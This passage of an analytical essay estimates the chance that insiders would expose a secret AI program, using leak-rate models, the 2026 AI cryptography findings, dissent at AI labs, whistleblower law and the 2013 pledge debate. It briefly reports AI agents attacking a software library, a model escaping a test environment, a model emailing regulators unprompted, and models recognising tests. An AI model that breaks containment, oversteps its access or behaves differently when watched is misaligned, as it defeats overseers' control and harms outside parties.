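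Even so, these operations became public much faster than Bletchley Park or Biopreparat, probably because they were visible to people who had never promised to keep quiet. A coup or an invasion has victims, foreign participants and witnesses, while codebreaking can be done inside a closed facility. The high exposure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often insiders leak, and a program confined to closed facilities should stay secret longer.

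Technology has made operations abroad harder to hide. Joseph and Poznansky (2018) argue in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure* that access to communications technology makes exposure more likely and leaders therefore less willing to act covertly. De Buchet (2025) recounts in *Crisis of Secrecy* that photographs taken on personal smartphones showed Russian troops in eastern Ukraine during Russia's 2014 intervention.

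Outsiders can sometimes work out a secret without a witness or a leak. The Manhattan Project was detected this way in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) argue that governments have to worry about circumstantial evidence as well as leaks, and may take a largely ineffective public action so that people will credit it with the results of a covert one.

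## How likely is it that insiders would expose a secret AI program?

In the previous section's formula, the probability that insiders expose a secret AI program depends on how many people know the secret, how likely each of them is to expose it in a given year, and how many years it has to last. History gives rough values for all three, but the yearly likelihood per person is so uncertain that the estimate can range from almost zero to near certainty.

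### What the program might look like

A secret AI program is one whose existence, scale or main results are hidden from the public. The simplest kind is a model that a company uses but does not release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, meaning that only the organization that developed a system can use it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. It is no secret that unreleased models exist, so the secret would be what a particular model can do or what the company has discovered with it.

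A government could also run the program. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered who would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Assuming someone builds it in the United States by 2035, on average they gave a 34 percent chance that the federal government would direct the project and acquire the result. They considered a government-led consortium of laboratories the most likely arrangement (14 percent), followed by a single private contractor (9 percent). They gave 3 or 4 percent each to a government laboratory, nationalizing a company and legally compelling one.

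The participants also gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project if the government led it. Multiplying this by the 34 percent chance they gave of a government-led project yields about a 16 percent chance of one under military or intelligence control, the kind most likely to be classified. This is only a loose guide, because the participants were very unsure of the 34 percent, with an average range of 11 to 61 percent, and the forecast did not cover whether the project would be secret.

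### How many people would know

Nobody has published a head count for such a program, so the best guide is earlier secret programs. The NSA cleared about 190 people for its warrantless surveillance program in the first month and 3,033 in just over five years. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand employees at most. It therefore seems reasonable to assume 200 people for a new program or a closely held discovery, and 2,000 for an established program. For 20,000 people to know, the program's purpose would have to be common knowledge across a very large company or a consortium of companies and agencies.

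Many more people could work on the program without knowing its purpose, as most Manhattan Project workers did. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, makes compartments the central principle for protecting AI research methods from theft, partly because fewer people then have complete knowledge. But the strictest measures it describes include isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would make the research harder. Automation could also reduce the number of people who know enough to leak, because the program would need fewer researchers. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their internal models to do the work of AI researchers.

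Staff turnover has the opposite effect, because people who leave still know the secret. If a program has 2,000 posts and replaces a fifth of its staff every year, the number of people who know about it will average 2,600 over its first three years.

### The chance of exposure over three years

For N people, a yearly leak rate of p per person and T years, the chance of exposure is:

1 − e^(−NpT)

The table uses three years and three values of p. The lowest value, 0.2 per million person-years, is the upper end of the commenter's guess and within the range for known leakers with Top Secret clearances. The other two are Grimes's estimates from PRISM and the FBI laboratory, which are probably too high because he derived them from secrets that came out.

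| People who know | p = 0.2 per million | p = 4.1 per million | p = 245 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 77% |
| 20,000 | 1.2% | 22% | Nearly 100% |

For example, a program with 2,000 people accumulates 6,000 person-years over three years. At 4.1 exposures per million person-years, the expected number of exposures is 0.0246, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.0246), or about 2.4 percent. Allowing for the turnover described above raises that probability to 3.1 percent. At the highest exposure rate, it raises the probability from 77 to 85 percent.

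The lowest rate understates the risk of exposure for a program whose staff see something gravely wrong, because most people with clearances never see such a thing. Suppose that one cleared person in 100 sees grave wrongdoing in a given year, and that all leaks motivated by conscience come from this group. The rate within the group is then 20 per million a year, and a program with 2,000 such people has an 11 percent chance of exposure over three years. If only one in 1,000 sees grave wrongdoing, the rate is 200 per million a year and the chance is 70 percent. Nobody knows which fraction is closer, so the low rate among all cleared people cannot show that a disturbing program is safe from exposure.

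### Counting witnesses instead

A more direct calculation considers only people who have seen the wrongdoing. If each witness has a chance w of ever speaking publicly, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of N witnesses speaks is:

1 − (1 − w)^N

If each witness has a one in 1,000 chance (w) of exposing the secret, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent with 200 witnesses and 86 percent with 2,000. A secret can therefore be likely to come out even when 999 in 1,000 witnesses would never reveal it.

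The figure of one in 1,000 is only an assumption, and the available evidence suggests it could be too high or too low. The earlier estimate, based on surveys of federal employees, was 1.4 to 2.8 known leakers per million witnesses per year. At that rate, 2,000 witnesses would have less than a 2 percent chance of producing a leaker in three years. But most of what those employees had seen was probably minor.

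The NSA's surveillance program suggests a much higher figure. Nearly a dozen officials talked to *The New York Times*, out of at most about 3,000 people who had been cleared, or roughly one in 300. At that rate, a program with 2,000 insiders would almost certainly be exposed. The rate is probably too high, because it comes from a program that was exposed and because some of the sources, like Thomas Tamm, were not on the access list. One in 1,000 lies between the two estimates, but they are too far apart to give it much support.

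An insider who speaks out must also be believed. If the public believed only one in ten of those who spoke out, a program with 2,000 witnesses would have about the same chance of exposure (18 percent) as one with 200 witnesses whom the public always believed.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

A recent case shows how AI companies and the government can keep a result secret, and how parts of it can still get out. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and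 did not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that talks between the companies and the Trump administration began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Google was also involved, but less than OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration asked the companies to pause their cryptography research, but it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency. Such a team would be a small version of the joint government and company program that the forecasters considered.

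The secret ended with an official announcement. On December 2 the NSA disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. VandeHei reports that the announcement came sooner than the companies had expected. Nobody can know how long the findings would have stayed secret if officials had not revealed them.

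Insiders had already leaked some information. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* described his message before the NSA's announcement. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reported that OpenAI had also put its research on breaking encryption on a "need to know" basis.

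Even one such leak is more than the rates in the table imply. If 2,000 people had known the secret for six months, the chance of any exposure would be 0.4 percent at the middle rate and 22 percent at the highest. But the message revealed a restriction on research, and more people may have known about the restriction than about the findings. The message did not identify a weakness, and the most sensitive details were still secret in early December.

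A count of people who leaked for ethical reasons would miss every way this secret reached the public. Nobody is known to have disclosed the findings because they thought it wrong to hide them, and the motive of whoever passed on Chen's message is unknown. Some of the anonymous sources in later news stories may have had permission to talk.

### False rumors and true ones

While the real findings were still secret, a different paper started a false rumor. On November 15 an Anthropic employee posted the 283-page paper in a chat channel for about 20 cryptography experts who were about to meet at MIT. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic on AI* reports that the employee asked them to share it only with close collaborators. The attack it described, on certain post-quantum methods, had no practical use because it would need an impossibly large quantum computer. Within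 two weeks a rumor was spreading that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking. Elon Musk told his nearly 240 million followers on X that he had heard this from a few people.

The paper had nothing to do with RSA. Faisal cites a *Financial Times* report that the findings disclosed to the government had not broken RSA-2048 either. James Lyne, who runs the SANS Institute, a security research firm, told CNN he suspected people had confused the theoretical paper with the confidential findings.

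But some of the speculation was right. On November 24 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were withholding at least one major cryptographic discovery. He also passed on a rumor that one or both of them had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, but said he didn't know how much to believe it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* notes that the comment has since been struck through. Eleven days after Aaronson's post, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses. An outsider who dismissed all the rumors because the most alarming one was false would have missed a real secret.

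Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that employees can unintentionally give away research ideas in casual conversations and conference talks. Such talk can leave outsiders suspecting that something exists without knowing what it is. The formula does not account for this partial exposure because it counts a secret as either kept or exposed.

### What silence tells an outsider

If nobody has exposed a secret AI program, that is some evidence that none exists, but how much depends on how likely exposure would have been. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a program exists, and then three years pass without a leak. If q is the chance that insiders would have exposed a real program by then, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

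0.2 × (1 − q) ÷ (0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8)

With 2,000 people and the middle rate, q is 2.4 percent, and three years of silence lower the probability only to 19.6 percent. With the highest rate, q is 77 percent and the probability falls to about 5 percent. An outsider who considered the two rates equally plausible would end up at about 13 percent.

The calculation assumes no false alarms, so silence is certain if no program exists. If false alarms are possible, outsiders also need to judge how strongly a rumor suggests that there is a program. If a rumor has a 50 percent chance of starting when there is a program and a 25 percent chance when there isn't, hearing one raises the probability of a program from 20 to 33 percent. A rumor that is equally likely either way should leave the probability at 20 percent.

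### Which input matters most

The leak rate matters most because it is the least certain. The highest rate in the table is more than 1,200 times the lowest, while the largest headcount is 100 times the smallest. Time matters less over any plausible period. For 2,000 people at the middle rate, keeping the secret for ten years instead of three raises the chance of a leak from 2.4 to about 8 percent.

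At the lowest leak rate, about 1.2 million people would have to know about a program before it was more likely than not to be exposed within three years. That number falls to about 56,000 at the middle rate and about 940 at the highest. A program's leaders can choose roughly how many people to tell, but they cannot know in advance how many of those people will come to think the program is wrong.

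The 2013 conclusion that project leaders "should not worry unduly" therefore holds for a small program whose staff see it much as most cleared people see their own work. With 200 people and either of the two lower rates, the chance of exposure over three years is a quarter of a percent or less. Leaders of a program that employs 2,000 people and gives them strong reasons to object would have reason to worry, because even one willing witness in 1,000 would probably be enough to expose it. The commenter's figures don't show which kind of program a secret AI program would be, since they describe the average cleared person rather than people who have learned something alarming.

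## Would people inside a secret AI program be more likely to speak out?

AI researchers criticize their employers in public, which people with clearances rarely do, and some of these researchers think the technology they are building could kill everyone. Both are reasons to expect a higher leak rate than among soldiers and intelligence staff. But the leaders of a secret program would choose whom to admit, and the people most opposed to AI development are the least likely to join or stay.

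### Public dissent at AI companies

The first big dispute was over whether former employees could speak at all. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked departing staff to sign a promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused in 2024, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

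That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that six of them signed anonymously. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers objected that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that whistleblower laws offered little help when the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed, so they accepted leaking in principle as a last resort.

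Dissent became more common in 2026. In February Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, and Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" (Scripps News, *AI safety shake-up*). In September Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Others had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

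David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 of its model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called the company's culture broken and said he was joining "a parade of former colleagues", as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports.

These people resigned and warned in general terms, but as far as anyone outside knows, none of them leaked a hidden program or result. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what it might do under pressure later.

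AI companies seem to leak, though. In September 2026, a news article reported that the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model, made its reasoning harder for humans to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two months later, the press had obtained Mark Chen's message telling researchers to avoid cryptography. If OpenAI had 10,000 employees and these were its only leaks that year, the rate would be 200 per million person-years, which is 1,000 times the 0.2 per million used earlier for cleared people.

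Much of that gap arises because the lower figure counts only leaks of conscience by people who risked prison, while OpenAI's sources mainly risked their jobs and their motives are unknown. The comparison is most useful for an unclassified program that a company runs on its own. In such a program, a rate in the hundreds per million is plausible for leaks of ordinary internal news, though staff might guard a major secret more carefully.

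### From dissent to leaking

A rough calculation shows how much the chance of a leak depends on the fraction of public critics who would also leak. If 10,000 people had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind by June 2024, the 13 signers would be 1.3 in every 1,000. The table assumes that a secret program has the same share of dissenters, and that some fraction of them would expose it.

| Share of dissenters who would leak | Chance of a leak with 200 insiders | Chance of a leak with 2,000 insiders |
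|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.6% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up a fortune is some reason to doubt the lowest one, but someone who leaked from a secret program would risk prison as well as money. The letter's signatures also leave out people who agreed with it but did not sign.

Beliefs about extinction could raise the share of people who speak out. Unlike most people with clearances, some AI researchers believe something is gravely wrong with their whole field. On September 10, 2026, Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Someone who believes this might readily accept a few years in prison to prevent it.

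People who believe AI is dangerous work on it anyway, which considerably weakens the argument that they would speak out. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work safe. A person who has accepted a 10 percent chance of extinction will not leak merely on learning that the project is dangerous, but might on learning that its leaders had concealed a specific disaster. Rai reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) that Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

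Good job prospects also make it easier to dissent. Benton was about to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when he explained his decision in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). But good prospects could either increase or reduce leaks. They make resigning more attractive to a worried researcher, as well as speaking out, and they don't remove the risk of prison for leaking.

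AI staff also come from a field where people publish their results and argue about them online. On September 11 Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. On October 1 OpenAI fired him, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its security team suspected them of giving details of model designs to an outside safety researcher and had asked them to unlock their personal phones.

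The three researchers deny breaking any rules. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. Colleagues don't know who is right, but they know the company will investigate its own safety researchers, so even those unused to secrecy may quickly learn to say less to outsiders.

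### Who would be inside

If the government ran the program, most of the controls described earlier would apply, including clearances and individual admission to a compartment. Screening might work better than usual. It normally fails to identify future leakers because they have no objections yet when they apply, but many AI dissenters have already published their objections. The program's leaders could exclude anyone who had signed an open letter about AI risk or posted an estimate of the probability of human extinction. They would lose some talented researchers and would still admit people who had kept their worries to themselves.

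Companies may come under pressure to adopt similar controls. S. 5601, a Senate bill introduced in September 2026 but not yet passed by Congress, would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover suppliers with contracts worth at least $100 million that either have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has.

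Compartments would leave many researchers without enough information to object. An engineer who makes training faster may not know what the finished model can do, or that anyone is hiding it.

Money and loyalty also keep people quiet. Anthropic's stock begins to vest after six months, so Coxon gave up all of his when he left after four months. An employee with years of vested shares has more to lose from a scandal, and probably more friends on the team. A government laboratory could not offer shares, but it could rely on patriotism and the threat of prosecution.

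Some insiders would keep the secret for fear of helping a rival. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, describes two common arguments: the United States must not let China build self-improving AI first, and each American company thinks it alone would use such a system morally. Bengio rejects both, but an insider who accepts either will think a leak would help someone worse. A leaker can in principle reveal that a program exists without revealing its methods, as Thomas Tamm did with the NSA's wiretapping. But with AI, even learning that an approach works could save a competitor months.

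### When the most worried people leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Bengio asked researchers to quit. He conceded that insiders have far more information than the public, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. He also wanted people to join efforts such as LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

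If many worried people take this advice and leave, fewer potential whistleblowers will remain. Suppose a program has 2,000 members, of whom 100 are deeply worried. Each worried member has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing a grave secret, and each of the other 1,900 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chance that at least one person exposes it is 70 percent, mostly because of the worried 5 percent. If 80 of them leave and are replaced by people like the majority, the chance falls to 33 percent.

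That calculation holds only if they leave before learning the secret, because someone who resigns afterward can still expose it. The timing of departures therefore matters as much as their number. People who quit in 2026 will know nothing about a program that begins in 2028, however willing they would have been to expose it.

Bengio's advice could still be right. If departures slow the companies or help build safer systems, that could be worth more than a somewhat better chance of exposing a secret program that may never exist. Several unexplained resignations from one team could also alert outsiders, much as the missing physics papers alerted Georgy Flyorov in 1942.

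### Fewer people, more AI agents

Automation could reduce the number of insiders much further. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. The company estimated, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

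Neither figure means that Anthropic needs fewer people yet. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the coding instead of doing it themselves, and each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company may be using automation to do more research with the same staff, but a secret program could use it to do the same research with fewer people.

Cutting staff by a quarter would make little difference to the risk of a leak. If each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the program, as assumed earlier, going from 2,000 people to 1,480 lowers the overall chance of exposure only from 86 to 77 percent. With 20 people, it would be 2 percent. Automation therefore matters most if it leaves only a small group in charge, chosen by leaders who know each member personally. Those few might know more than any engineer does now, because someone who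 supervises many AI agents sees more of a project than someone who writes one part of it.

The agents would need access to the program's files too, and security planners have begun to treat them as possible insiders. An agent could disclose a secret deliberately. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, a Claude model that found evidence of fraud at a fictional company, and had been told to act boldly, sometimes emailed regulators or journalists. A program's leaders can run such tests thousands of times before giving a model access, which they can't do with a person. But the results may be misleading, because models now routinely recognize when they are being tested, according to Coxon.

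AI agents can also expose a secret program by accident, a risk that counts of human leakers don't include. Rai reports that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May 2026, and that outside researchers disclosed the attack that September. An agent that gets out of a secret laboratory and breaks into someone else's computers leaves evidence with a victim who never agreed to keep the program secret.

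### AI whistleblower law

Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. Sayidali and colleagues consider an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. New York's law is broader than most, and the state invited AI whistleblowers to come forward in September 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*.

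Three newer measures deal with AI more directly:

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | A bill, still pending in November 2026 | Has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who it protects | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, including contractors and former staff |
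| What they can report | Dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage; violations of the law itself | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of EU law |
| Gap for secret government work | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity | Would not legalize the disclosure of classified information to the press | Leaves classified information to other laws |

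California's law protects fewer people than its sponsors first intended. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who happens to find a hidden result but has no responsibility for safety incidents would have to rely on older state laws. Congress may also override the state's rules. Saxena (2026) describes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* a House proposal to replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by December one of the proposal's two authors was reworking it to override only weaker state laws.

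The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it that May, and 22 groups later endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it, senators will have to reintroduce it.

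The EU directive gives the most protection to people who want to tell the public. It protects them if official reports have brought no adequate response, or if they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so a secret defense program could easily fall outside the Act.

Classification would affect American employees most. Laws against retaliation limit what an employer can do to a worker, but they are no defense to an Espionage Act charge. Cleared staff would have to use the intelligence channels described earlier, which do not cover disagreements about policy. An official could easily treat a warning that a system is too dangerous to build as a policy disagreement.

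### Assessors inside the companies

Companies have recently started to let in outsiders whose job is to look for and report problems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators embedded access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Anthropic followed through on October 15, announcing that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

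A few assessors could matter more than hundreds of employees. One assessor with an even chance of finding and reporting a hidden danger is as likely to expose it as about 690 employees together, if each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The arrangement may also recover some of the oversight lost when worried staff leave, since Benton also went to METR.

Assessors still depend on the company to show them relevant information and on employees to talk frankly. Korbak says he was told that OpenAI was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Other employees may now be more guarded with assessors. The agreements are voluntary, so a company could exclude a particular project. If the government classified the project, assessors would need clearances to stay, and publishing what they found could expose them to prosecution.

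## Would the prospect of a leak restrain a secret AI program?

Leaders who fear a leak may take precautions that slow their own work, even if nobody leaks. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, the 2013 post that prompted the commenter's argument, proposed using this effect against unsafe AI projects. Researchers would publicly sign a "UFAI Whistleblower Pledge", promising to fight the unsafe development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) through internal channels, with outside allies, or even by telling the public.

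The pledge was meant to work mainly by making managers doubt that their staff would keep secrets. If enough researchers signed, managers would turn down good candidates, make people work in pairs on sensitive files and tell everyone less, which would slow the project. The commenter's reply that leaks are rare is therefore only a partial answer, because managers' fear of leaks could slow the project even if nobody leaked.

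### Secrecy as a tax

Another participant in the thread noted that WikiLeaks was largely meant to cause this kind of fear. Julian Assange had developed the idea in two essays, "State and Terrorist Conspiracies" and "Conspiracy as Governance", which Scoop's *Wikileaks' Julian Assange and Conspiracy Theories* (2010) dates to November 10 and December 3, 2006. He compared conspirators to nails in a board and their communications to twine looped between the nails. Cutting enough of the twine leaves all the conspirators in place but unable to plan together.

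In a post of December 31, 2006, which History of Information's *Wikileaks Manifesto* reproduces, Assange argued that the more secretive or unjust an organization is, the more its leaders fear leaks. He expected them to respond by restricting internal communication, which he called a "secrecy tax". The organization would then think less clearly, adapt more slowly and lose ground to more open rivals.

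Compartments could slow a secret program considerably by limiting who can exchange ideas. Among 2,000 people there are about 2 million pairs who could do so. If leaders divide the staff into 20 compartments of 100, only 99,000 pairs, about 5 percent, can still talk freely. Most of the other pairs had nothing useful to tell each other, so the program would lose less than 95 percent of its output. But its leaders can't know in advance which conversations would have solved a problem.

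The physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy slowed work at Los Alamos. Young soldiers in his group ran bomb calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months. Secrecy alone probably did not make the work nine times slower, since Feynman may have embellished the story and the group had also found better ways to run the machines. The Manhattan Project also built a bomb in three years even though it restricted what its workers knew.

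Assange's own website provided a larger test in November 2010, when it began publishing State Department cables. When the White House asked the department how it would respond, Patrick Kennedy, the undersecretary for management, suggested disconnecting the cable database from SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to Secret. The White House agreed, according to *Time*'s "State Pulls the Plug On SIPRNet." The Pentagon also blocked removable media, required a second person to approve some transfers and installed monitoring software. Felix Stalder (2010), who studies digital culture, quoted the *Time* article as a sign that Assange's tax was taking effect.

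Scientific American reported that the cutoff drastically reduced data sharing meant to prevent another September 11. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2010) called it a "knee-jerk response" that could bring back the intelligence failures of the 1990s. But Serbu reported that Kennedy later told a Senate committee his department was still sending other agencies millions of messages by other routes, at the same rate as before. Kennedy had proposed the cutoff, so he had a reason to play down any harm it did. He did concede that foreign governments had become less willing to share information with the United States.

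### How much delay would leaders accept?

The post's author responded to the argument that leaks are rare by saying that leaders become nervous at any reasonable chance of one leak, and that bureaucracies respond to scandals with excessive rules. The SIPRNet cutoff supports the second claim better than the first, because it followed the loss of 250,000 cables rather than the threat of a leak. Agencies also don't always keep up their precautions. For example, the number of privileged users at the NSA grew after Snowden's leak.

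Leaders who weighed the risk calmly might accept very little delay to prevent leaks. Suppose a program of 2,000 people needs three years, a leak would set it back by one year, and precautions would remove the risk entirely. At the middle leak rate used earlier, the chance of exposure is 2.4 percent, so the expected delay from leaks is about nine days. Precautions that slowed the work by 1 percent would add about 11 days, which is more than the delay they would prevent.

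If leaders believe that one insider in 1,000 would expose the program, they would put the chance of exposure at 86 percent, and precautions would be worth taking even if they slowed the work by up to 22 percent. A pledge could therefore delay a program considerably by changing what its leaders believe about their staff. Leaders would accept even more delay if they expected a leak to end the program.

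However, a secret AI program would already take most of these precautions against foreign spies, so a pledge could add only the extra precautions the program's leaders took because of it. That burden would also fall on careful projects. In 2013, some researchers wanted to keep their methods secret so that reckless developers could not copy them, and one participant warned that leakers would be a problem for those researchers too.

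### Objections to the pledge

Several participants pointed out that a public pledge would give employers a list of people to avoid. A government program would hire researchers who had not signed, or who promised to break the pledge for national security. It would then have fewer people who cared about safety, and such people can be useful inside a program. One participant gave the example of the Manhattan Project scientists who thoroughly investigated whether a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere.

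How easily a secret program could avoid hiring people who pledge to expose dangerous projects depends on how many sign. It could easily exclude them if 1 percent of capable researchers signed, but if 80 percent did, it would have to hire signers or do without most of the field. The open letter of 2024 had only 13 signers, while Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to matter in frontier AI development. An anonymous survey might work better than a pledge. If a third of AI researchers said they would expose a dangerous secret project, managers would have reason to worry about everyone and no names to exclude.

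Another participant compared the pledge to promises of sexual abstinence, because people who sign either one don't know how they will feel later. Janet Rosenbaum, a public health researcher, reported in 2009 that five years after pledging abstinence, young people were as likely to have had premarital sex as similar people who had not pledged, and 82 percent of the pledgers denied ever having pledged. AI researchers may know themselves better than teenagers do, but they would be promising to risk prison. Even if many signers would break the pledge, it could still frighten managers who expect a few to keep it.

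One participant suggested pledging money instead, to support anyone who suffered a great personal loss by exposing the risks of AI development. This seems better because it reduces what a whistleblower has to lose, and the donors can be people whom no AI project would want to hire.

Exposure could also make an arms race worse. A government might speed up its project after a leak for fear of losing its lead, and other governments might start their own. The post itself quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the dangers of AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They agreed that the government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

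The history of the atomic bomb gives this objection some support. Stalin's spies told him about the American project during the war, but he did not put the Soviet effort under a powerful new committee until two weeks after Hiroshima. Learning that a rival is far from success may not slow a program down either. By the end of 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

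On the other hand, a leak could make an international agreement easier, since governments can hardly negotiate limits on projects they deny having.

### What exposure has changed

Participants in the thread also doubted that exposing a program would stop it. One thought Snowden was not going to end universal surveillance, and another answered that it was too early to tell. Thirteen years later, the results are mixed:

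| Program | Exposed | What Congress did | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping without warrants | 2005 | Authorized a similar program in 2008 | Continues in that form |
| Bulk collection of Americans' phone records | 2013 | Ended it in 2015 | Ended |
| PRISM | 2013 | Renewed the 2008 law in 2018 and 2024 | Law has lapsed, but collection continues |

After the 2005 story, the Bush administration continued the wiretapping and looked for a firmer legal basis. Congress supplied one in 2008 with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). According to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), Section 702 was meant to legalize the program retroactively. It lets the government compel phone and internet companies to provide foreign targets' communications, including traffic on the internet "backbone" (Grayer,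 *FISA*, 2026). Congress also gave companies that had already helped immunity from lawsuits. The leak thus led to a public law and yearly court approval in place of a secret presidential order, but it did not end the surveillance.

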